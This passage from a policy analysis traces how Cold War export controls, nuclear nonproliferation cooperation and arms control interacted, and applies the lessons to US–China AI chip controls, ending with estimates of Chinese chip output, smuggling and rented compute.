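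After the summit, the administration reopened the case, arguing that foreign companies sold comparable machines. A Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss bearing manufacturer, watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side, and found them equally capable. The Defense Department withdrew its objection, and the committee reversed itself with little discussion. According to GAO, nobody addressed whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling. The approval also contradicted Nixon's stated policy, which did not allow foreign availability to justify a sale that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

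The United States offered the machines and, as far as the files show, asked for nothing in return. Officials knew that the machines would probably relieve Soviet military shortages of precision bearings. The dispute is over whether they also made Soviet missiles more accurate. A standard formula shows why that mattered:

chance of destroying a silo = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ M)²)

Here R is how close a warhead must land to destroy the silo, and M is the missile's median miss distance. If R is 300 metres and M is 400, one reliable warhead has a 32 per cent chance of destroying it. Halving the miss distance to 200 metres raises the chance to 79 per cent. SALT I did not limit accuracy, so better guidance could make a Soviet force of the same size much more threatening to American missiles.

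There is little evidence for critics' allegation that the grinders gave the Soviet Union the bearings it needed to guide multiple warheads. Soviet engineers flight-tested such missiles in 1973, so they had started designing them before the sale. The Soviet Union could also have bought Swiss grinders, and guidance depends on much more than bearings. American intelligence agencies later decided that they had overestimated the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main missiles in the dispute. The grinders may well have made good bearings cheaper and more plentiful, but no published evidence shows how much they improved the missiles' accuracy.

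The case is a fairly direct test of what happens when suppliers think denial has failed. Officials approved the sale because they believed the Soviet Union could get the grinders elsewhere. They could have asked for a limit on missile accuracy or testing in exchange, but the files contain no sign that they did.

### The Kama River truck plant

The Soviet Union bought equipment from several Western countries for a huge truck plant on the Kama River, and Nixon decided that American companies should take part. In 1972 the Commerce Department licensed five advanced milling machines for the plant, the project's first American goods under CoCom embargo. A licence for a large computer to run the plant's foundry followed in 1975.

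In return for supplying the computer, the US government asked for safeguards against its use in weapons research. A task force drew up ten conditions. American staff would stay on site for four or five years and report how the plant used its computer time, and the supplier would train as few Soviet workers as possible. The supplier objected that the Soviet authorities might accuse its employees of spying for collecting this information. As a compromise, a plant representative sent monthly reports to the American embassy, and the supplier countersigned them.

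This early attempt to monitor how a rival used a computer was weak. The plant reported on itself, and *Technology and East-West Trade* gives good reason to think that American officials only spot-checked the bulky printouts, if they analysed them at all. By 1983 the Commerce Department could not find the final licence, so GAO could not confirm that it had included all the safeguards.

The military benefit came from the trucks. The Soviet Union adapted equipment at the plant to make military vehicles, and Kama trucks later carried troops into Afghanistan. Even perfect American monitoring of the computer would not have prevented this.

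### Jackson–Vanik and the failed trade agreement

The trade agreement of October 1972 was the most ambitious attempt at linkage. The United States offered most-favoured-nation status, meaning the tariffs it charged most countries, and government-backed credit from its Export-Import Bank. The Soviet Union agreed to pay $722 million to settle its debts for American wartime supplies, most of which it would pay only after receiving the lower tariffs. Kissinger also hoped the prospect of trade would encourage Soviet restraint abroad.

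An amendment by Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then withheld the favorable tariffs and credits from communist countries that restricted emigration, chiefly to help Soviet Jews. According to the State Department's history of the period, Kissinger had to negotiate with Jackson, and they reached an informal agreement in October 1974. Kissinger passed on assurances that Moscow would ease emigration, and Jackson agreed that the president could waive the trade restrictions.

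The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already rejected this version of events in a private letter to Kissinger, which the Soviet news agency Tass published five days after the Senate passed the bill. In the letter, Gromyko insisted that emigration was entirely an internal matter, according to JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. JTA's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade* reports that Congress also capped Export-Import Bank credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years unless it approved more. In January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement into force. JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* quotes Jackson calling this "an egregious Soviet breach of good faith".

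By then the offer was small. Tariffs made little difference to Soviet exports, which were mainly raw materials. Credit mattered more, but it was capped at an average of $75 million a year. By comparison, West Germany, France and Japan together gave the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe nearly $12 billion in official export credits in 1977.

The emigration figures do not settle whether the pressure worked:

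| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | More than 14,000 | |
| 1972 | 31,500 | Trade agreement signed |
| 1973 | Almost 35,000 | House of Representatives passes Jackson–Vanik in December |
| 1974 | 20,700 | Senate follows a year later |
| 1975 | 13,300 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 14,300 | |
| 1977 | 16,700 | |
| 1978 | Nearly 30,000 | |
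| 1979 | About 50,000 (projected) | SALT II signed |

One interpretation is that Moscow raised emigration in the early 1970s to head off the amendment, cut it in anger, and raised it again to help SALT II through the Senate. On this view, the threat of the amendment was more effective at increasing emigration than the law itself. The other interpretation is that emigration depended on how many people applied to leave. The 1973 Middle East war and a shortage of professional jobs made Israel less attractive, while emigration to the United States kept rising. Limited surveys of Soviet Jews suggested that officials refused fewer than 5 per cent of applications throughout. Official figures on applications might have settled the question, but the Soviet government kept them secret.

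The largest fall came in 1974, before the law took effect, so a reaction to its final passage cannot fully explain the decline. After 1979 relations collapsed, and by 1984 fewer than 1,000 Jews a year were leaving, which fits the view that Moscow controlled the flow. The amendment had clearer results with Romania and Hungary, which gave assurances on emigration and received yearly waivers. For the Soviet Union, publicly accepting such terms would have meant giving way to its main rival.

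### The computer sales of 1978 and the Afghanistan embargo

In July 1978 the Carter administration blocked the sale of an American computer to Tass in protest at the trials of Soviet dissidents. The manufacturer had already reduced the machine's capabilities to make it safe to export. Tass turned to a French supplier. The administration wanted better treatment of the dissidents, but Anatoly Shcharansky, the best known, stayed in prison until a prisoner exchange in 1986. Carter did not make the SALT talks depend on the trials, and he signed SALT II less than a year after blocking the sale.

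President Jimmy Carter combined export denial and arms control after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. He stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain, suspended licences for advanced technology and asked the Senate to delay SALT II. He demanded that Soviet troops withdraw and in effect offered a return to normal trade, but the troops stayed for nine years. Argentina and other exporters replaced much of the grain, and President Ronald Reagan ended the grain embargo in April 1981 under pressure from American farmers.

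The technology measures came too late to stop some transfers. In January 1980 the government suspended three licences for metal coatings that could improve military jet engines, and then revoked them. It relied on essentially the same information it had used to approve them 21 months earlier, and the company had already handed over all the technical data. The government also revoked licences for two industrial lasers after one had shipped.

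In the draft paper *Some Constraints on Western Use of Economic Sanctions Against the Soviet Union*, Commerce Department official Lenz (1981) judged unilateral American pressure "only modestly successful" and found flaws in the multilateral attempts too. The record supports even less optimism about large demands, such as a withdrawal from Afghanistan or a change in the Soviet state's treatment of dissidents. American trade was worth too little to the Soviet Union, and other countries could replace too much of it, to secure either concession.

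These cases are also poor evidence about arms control itself, because Washington asked for help in Vietnam, freer emigration, leniency towards dissidents and a military withdrawal. It did not offer to relax CoCom in return for fewer missiles.

### Looser controls for China

CoCom changed its policy toward China twice. During the Korean War, its members set up a special committee, ChinCom, to apply stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. They dropped the extra restrictions in 1957. Levin and colleagues recount that in 1983 the United States gave China wider access to advanced technology while keeping strict controls on the Soviet Union. CoCom followed two years later with easier procedures for China.

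By the 1980s, the United States saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and was relaxing its export controls on the country. Neither Chinese self-sufficiency nor an arms agreement explains this change, since China had tested its first nuclear weapon almost twenty years earlier and had accepted no cap on its arsenal. Some Americans had warned in 1979 that building up China at Soviet expense would be dangerous. The United States stopped relaxing its controls after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989.

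### Substitutes, complements or independent policies

If denial and arms control were substitutes, weaker denial should have led to more arms control. The 1970s fit this pattern best. The value of CoCom exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and in those years the superpowers negotiated SALT I and most of SALT II. Washington tightened the embargo in 1980, and the superpowers then signed no major arms treaty until 1987. CoCom also shortened its control list in 1990 and 1991, which coincided with START I.

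The INF Treaty came while export controls were strict, and the large reductions in controls in the 1950s produced no arms control treaty. The view that arms control substituted for export denial also lacks a case in which officials gave up on withholding something and negotiated a mutual limit on it instead. Weaker denial meant more sales. In the 1970s the United States, CoCom's strictest member, requested about half of the exceptions to the controls, largely because its companies led in computers.

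The two policies could instead have complemented each other, with treaties limiting the number of weapons and CoCom slowing improvements in their quality. Successful denial might also have made an arms race more expensive for Moscow and an agreement more attractive. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned publicly that advances in electronics were transforming conventional weapons, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that race. This reading explains why Washington kept CoCom while it negotiated. However, Soviet industry would have lagged in electronics anyway, and the United States relaxed controls on bearing grinders in 1972, just after signing an agreement that left accuracy unlimited. If it had been using denial to fill the gaps in the treaty, it would have tightened those controls.

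The view that export denial and arms control developed independently explains more of the record. The Korean War, allies' commercial interests and relations with China changed the embargo, while the Cuban missile crisis, nuclear parity and reconnaissance satellites made the treaties possible. But complete independence cannot explain why the two policies sometimes changed together. In March 1972, two months before the Moscow summit, Nixon overruled two departments and let another CoCom member sell Poland the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits. In 1980, export licensing and SALT II both suffered setbacks.

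The state of political relations can account for both export denial and arms control, without either policy causing the other. Nixon and Kissinger wanted an arms deal as part of détente and cared little about its details, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze. Détente also favoured trade. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged both trade and arms control, and the end of the Cold War helped both. Five agreements are too few to rule out a modest effect of either policy on the other, but the dates fit two largely separate policies responding to the political climate better than they fit a move from one policy to the other.

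Arms control outlasted CoCom only because the rivalry had ended. CoCom's members closed it while Russia still depended on Western electronics. CoCom's looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, names no target country, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that Russia is a member.

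## Joint American and Soviet limits on third countries

While the United States withheld electronics from the Soviet Union through CoCom, the two governments worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Neither had to cut its own forces or stop competing with the other. This arrangement differs from a supplier cartel aimed at a rival because the rival helps run it, and from bilateral arms control because third countries bear most of the limits. Washington and Beijing could similarly limit other countries' access to AI compute, an option missing from the argument that they will be forced to accept mutual limits.

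### Kennedy's approach to Moscow in 1963

President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia, and in January 1963 he told his advisers that the main purpose of the test ban talks with Moscow was to stop or delay it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to trace his attempts to get Soviet help. The diplomat Averell Harriman suggested that the two powers could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed possible measures, including propaganda, blockades, air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone, and thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

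Some officials talked casually about using force. According to a diary entry about a White House meeting that June, William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, said that with Soviet help the Chinese could be "handled", even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) reproduces the entry.

Soviet officials kept bringing up West Germany. When national security adviser McGeorge Bundy proposed a private exchange about China in May, the Soviet ambassador complained about the Multilateral Force (MLF), a planned NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a role in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the MLF, but his secretary of state objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

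In July Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would not discuss it, and said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that he had pressed the subject whenever possible "without anything to show for it". He suspected that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China by getting as many other countries as possible to sign the test ban. According to the New Zealand Press Association, China's official news agency had already accused the United States of exploiting the Sino-Soviet split to keep China from becoming a nuclear power.

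Hughes (1963) judged in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence memorandum, that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. But Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev would have found it politically untenable to discuss action against another communist country with American envoys. Burr and Richelson (2001) report in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked American attack but still saw possibilities for joint action with the Soviet Union. Bundy met the Soviet ambassador again at the end of the month, without result, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. In 1969 the positions were reversed, when a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear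 sites. The Nixon administration gave him no encouragement.

### Writing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to write a general rule than to coerce a particular country. In 1965 they submitted rival drafts of a non-proliferation treaty and argued about the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed NATO nuclear fleet. Washington let the MLF lapse, and in late 1966 the negotiators privately agreed on wording that barred nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. This wording allowed American weapons to stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. In August 1967 the two governments gave the disarmament conference in Geneva identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank. They filled it in the following January.

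Other countries then won stronger promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology, a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India refused to sign, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons while everyone else gave up the right to have any.

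Moscow and Washington wanted the treaty for partly different reasons. In his review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. This helps explain why the treaty succeeded after Kennedy's 1963 approach to Moscow had failed. Kennedy had wanted help against China but had not offered to give up the MLF, while the treaty gave the Soviet Union what it most wanted, a legal barrier to a West German bomb.

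### The secret suppliers' meetings in London

India's 1974 nuclear test led suppliers to cooperate more closely on exports. American officials worried that growing competition to sell reactors would spread the means to build weapons, according to the Wilson Center, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised secret talks with other suppliers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes him as slightly reluctant, concerned about proliferation but just as keen to stop American officials from "charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

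In October 1974 the State Department (1974) cabled its Moscow embassy about the project, the first step toward including the Soviet Union. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan met in London on 23 April 1975. Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that the participants generally agreed to make buyers promise not to use their imports for nuclear explosives (*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*). The suppliers finished negotiating their guidelines that November, according to *Memorandum from George S. Springsteen* (1975).

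Disagreements in London did not follow Cold War lines. According to a summary of a British file, *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), Soviet delegates discussed stronger controls with British officials and wanted parallel steps at the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doubted that some American proposals were practical. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed requiring buyers to accept safeguards on their whole nuclear fuel cycle. Most delegations agreed but France did not, according to another summary, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). The suppliers adopted such a requirement only in 1992.

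The suppliers also disagreed about secrecy. At a meeting in June 1976, Sweden and others wanted to reveal the group's existence so that governments buying nuclear goods would not become suspicious, while other delegations thought confidentiality kept the group flexible (*Pages 20-23 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023)). In November they put off publication again, as the American embassy in London reported to the State Department (1976). The suppliers published their guidelines in 1978.

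The superpowers remained rivals inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In March 1977, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, opposed admitting more members because the Soviet Union would gain access to Western suppliers' dealings with their customers (Hibbs 2017, *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*). But Hibbs quotes a recollection that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to "keep our politics out of the NSG". Each watched its own allies and clients especially closely, including East Germany, Cuba and North Korea for the Soviet Union, and West Germany, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea for the United States.

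The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on enforcement. When a West German exporter diverted Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan, Washington and Moscow both pursued the case. Moscow later cracked down on officials in Ukraine who had exported heavy water in lots just under 1,000 kilograms, the amount at which controls applied. Chip designers have similarly made chips that fall just under American performance thresholds.

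Throughout this period, the Soviet Union took part in the suppliers' meetings in London while CoCom, in Paris, restricted exports to it. American chip controls on China therefore do not rule out Chinese help in restricting other countries. But the Soviet Union made its own reactors and nuclear fuel, so the suppliers' rules did not stop it from getting what it needed. Under a joint regime for chips, by contrast, China would have to enforce limits on a product that the United States still restricts for China.

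### The South African test site in 1977

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American reconnaissance confirmed the finding within days. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed South Africa, and on 23 August Carter announced that it had promised not to test.

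Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and little influence there, so it supplied information and left Western governments to apply the pressure. France had particular leverage because it was building South Africa's first nuclear power station. Moscow also had a propaganda motive, since the discovery embarrassed the West over its ties to the apartheid government.

South Africa abandoned the site but continued its weapons programme. It built six bombs with uranium from its own enrichment plant, then dismantled them around 1990, as apartheid and South Africa's part in the war in Angola were ending. Hibbs reports that the superpowers shared intelligence on the programme through the 1980s and early 1990s. Together they had prevented a test, because satellites could detect the preparations, but they did not prevent South Africa from making bombs inside a closed building.

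### Coe and Vaynman's model of collusion

Scholars have described the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for benefits. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty needed both coercion and voluntary compliance. The superpowers could coerce the few countries determined to build a bomb only because most others complied willingly, and those others needed to believe that the superpowers would stop their neighbours from building one.

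Suppose 20 countries could build nuclear weapons and the superpowers can coerce only four of them to hold back. If 16 accept a bargain to forgo the weapons, the superpowers can coerce the other four. If only ten accept, six of the others get the bomb, and the countries that accepted have reason to change their minds. Inducements therefore make coercion more feasible by reducing the number of countries the superpowers have to coerce.

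The superpowers also had to work together. If only one pressed a country to give up its nuclear programme, it would bear the whole burden, and its rival could win the country over by offering protection. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have agreed on a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s but saw more advantage in helping selected allies. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China used their new weapons to defy them. Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries stayed out of the treaty or broke it, and they infer that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

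Nuti doubts this account of the superpowers' motives. He thinks fear of a German bomb and the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength mattered more than unruly allies. The records of 1963 support him on Germany, since the Soviet ambassador answered a question about China by complaining about the MLF. Nuti also notes that both superpowers overlooked proliferation when they had more urgent aims. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because India could help balance China. The two governments therefore colluded less consistently than the model implies.

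The model assumes two superpowers. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. To extend the model's reasoning to a much weaker partner, suppose it costs 30 units to stop one country's programme, and the weaker power gains 20 if it stops.

| Benefit to the stronger power | Most the weaker power can pay | Result |
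|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | Each pays 15 and gains 5 |
| 20 | 5 | The stronger power would have to pay 25 to gain 20, so neither acts |
| 40 | 5 | The stronger power gains 15 with help, or 10 if it acts alone |

When the stronger power cares enough to act alone, it hardly needs the weaker one's contribution. But the weaker power could still sell technology to the target or protect it. If that raised the cost of acting from 30 to 50, a stronger power that stood to gain 40 would give up. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 units, the net gain it would otherwise lose, for the weaker power's restraint. The weaker power matters mainly because it could help the target, and the more harm that help would do, the better the terms it can demand.

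### Could the United States and China restrict others together?

A similar regime for compute would require the United States and China both to be significant exporters, so that each had something to withhold. They would also have to share a fear of what others might do with AI, and offer the excluded countries enough that most would comply.

China does not yet export many AI chips. According to ServerNews, Huawei's Eric Xu says the company cannot make enough to meet demand in China and has no plans to expand abroad, though it supplies a limited number of foreign customers. Washington would therefore gain little today from a Chinese promise not to export. But small exports could matter for some dangers. If Huawei sold abroad a tenth of the output that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026, the buyers would get 88,000 H100e. That is less than 0.4 per cent of Nvidia's output, but at a third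 of their rated speed the chips could repeat GPT-4's training run in about eight days with 16-bit arithmetic, or about four with 8-bit.

Export rules might be easier to agree on before Chinese companies have many foreign customers, though Beijing may be just as reluctant to give up a future market as an existing one. Commercial interests have led members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to claim or create exceptions to its rules. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to India under a safety exception that nearly every other member thought did not apply. In 2008 the United States pushed through its own exception for India, and in 2010 China announced two more reactors for Pakistan, claiming that an older agreement allowed them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is now also eroding the nuclear regime.

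Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects for the new US–China dialogue. These dangers would threaten both countries, but a shared fear does not guarantee joint action. The American approach to Moscow in 1963 failed even though both governments opposed the Chinese bomb. There is also no obvious country whose AI worries Beijing as much as a West German bomb worried Moscow. Washington now restricts chip exports to Singapore and Malaysia mainly because the chips might reach China, so China has little reason to help enforce the restrictions.

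Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping non-state actors. Developers in both countries, including China's DeepSeek, publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A group that wants to misuse one does not need the chips that trained it, and because the model is not sold, no supplier can ask about the group's intentions. Limits on chip exports could still make it harder for others to train new models. To stop the spread of existing capabilities, the two governments would have to agree on which models developers may publish. Here China resembles the weaker power that can do great harm by not cooperating, because its open models can spread capabilities that its chip industry could not supply.

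The bargain for excluded countries would probably be the hardest part. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons can still generate nuclear power. A limit on compute would restrict a commercial industry directly, so governments would want more in return, such as guaranteed access to rented compute or to the most capable models. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement offers chips in exchange for safeguards, but it would work only if suppliers kept their promises. Middle powers have reason to doubt that they would after the diffusion rule, which gave companies from most countries worse terms than companies from close American allies and drew objections from allied governments. India's complaint about the nuclear treaty would also apply to any regime that let the United States and China build freely while limiting everyone else.

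China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role in a fairer system of AI governance, a position foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated while welcoming the talks with Washington. A secret club on the London model would contradict that position and confirm other governments' suspicions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a possible compromise, since the superpowers agreed on the main terms in private and then let other countries amend the draft before the General Assembly voted. But a similar treaty would give China special rights, which Beijing would have to justify to the developing countries whose support it seeks at the United Nations.

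## Measurements of China's self-sufficiency in AI chips

Washington can limit Chinese compute without Beijing's consent as long as China depends on American suppliers and their partners for it. Analysts have to use memory supplies, company roadmaps, indictments and press leaks to infer how close China is to ending that dependence. Their figures for Chinese self-sufficiency range from about 1 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, mostly because they measure different things.

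### Huawei's output in 2026

Because memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimates how much Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory could equip. The last column below splits Epoch AI's total by chip, counting each Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
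| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimates the stockpile by assuming that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the American ban, then subtracting those used in Huawei's earlier chips. The smuggling figures are guesses based on unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but that report may be based on the same company plans.

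Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, providing 23 million H100e of compute, 26 times Huawei's total. Nvidia would ship 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would provide 6.6 times as much compute (3.9 H100e compared with 0.59), which together account for the whole gap. Huawei would produce only 15 per cent of Nvidia's compute if it made as many chips without improving them, and 25 per cent if it matched Nvidia's quality without making more chips.

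Huawei's share is just under 4 per cent on these estimates. The exact number of chips is quite uncertain, but Epoch AI finds that Huawei's share would reach only 6 per cent even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

### What Chinese memory can support

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpiled foreign memory in 2026, so a second calculation counts only HBM from CXMT and XMC. It uses forecasts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that it takes five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip.

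On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 120,000 H100e in 2026, or 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it would make about 1 million, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

Over those two years, the gap comes to depend less on memory supply and more on chip performance. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM falls from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to nine times because its chips improve faster. China could therefore make great progress in memory and still lose much of the benefit. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. By that measure, its output rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

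The 1 per cent figure leaves out Huawei's 950PR, whose slower memory is probably Chinese too. Adding those chips raises the total Huawei can make with Chinese memory in 2026 to about 500,000 H100e, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Manufacturing problems could lower these figures. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of the output is usable. The figures could also be higher if HBM production grows faster. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where 18 times as many Chinese wafers go into HBM as at the end of 2026. That would be a lot of compute by today's standards, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

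### Other estimates of Chinese output

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025, multiplies published estimates of how many chips Huawei could make by the performance figures in Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps. For an aggressive case, it doubles the number of chips. The Institute for Progress, whose figures Feith cites in an article for the Hudson Institute, compared Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's.

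| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's compute |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's compute |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million chips | About 4% of Nvidia's compute |
| Institute for Progress | Equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s | 1–2% of American compute |

McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now also estimates 800,000 for 2025. Analysts had evidently underestimated Huawei, but the correction barely changes the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's because Nvidia's is so much larger.

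None of these estimates covers the whole Chinese industry. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts total Chinese supply in 2026 at up to 3.5 million chips, including 1.6 million from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu, and 300,000 from Cambricon. If all of them matched the average performance of Huawei's chips, they would provide about 2 million H100e, or 9 per cent of Nvidia's output. But foreign factories made about 1 million of the 3.5 million. Excluding those chips lowers the share to around 6 per cent, and it would be lower still as a share of the output of all American designers, including Google and Amazon.

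China's supply of chips made abroad is now at risk. The American rule of November 2026 also closed a self-certification route that foreign foundries had used to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu.

### Smuggled chips

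Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. One starts with chips that left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100e went to China or disappeared by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators have detected a quarter of the smuggling.

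The other estimate starts with sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. It then samples repeatedly from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

| Method | Median, H100e through 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from legal suppliers | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
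| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about a third of the compute inside China at the time. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. If they found 10 per cent of it, the same allegations imply eight times as much smuggling as if they found 80 per cent. Two cases also account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, Nvidia located only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported, and the missing chips may not all have gone to China.

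Earlier estimates by other groups fall within Epoch AI's range, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from one of them. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The discrepancy is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it does not identify the chips.

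### Rented chips and China's total compute

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds to China's usable compute without importing chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the about 20 million H100e of American chips sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies without cloud businesses, and capacity reserved for leading American AI developers. This leaves about 9 million H100e for rent to anyone, which is the most Chinese customers could have rented.

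Estimates of what they actually rent are much lower. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the Institute for Progress's autumn 2026 report, reports that the institute's estimate is about 1 million H100e for the current year. ChinaTalk estimates 1.2 million in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It finds that three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold almost all the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, which should make enforcement easier.

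The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e of compute, counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign rentals. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips, with rentals growing to 2.8 million. The institute made this forecast before the November rule, while urging Washington to restrict such rentals, so the forecast describes what would happen without new restrictions.

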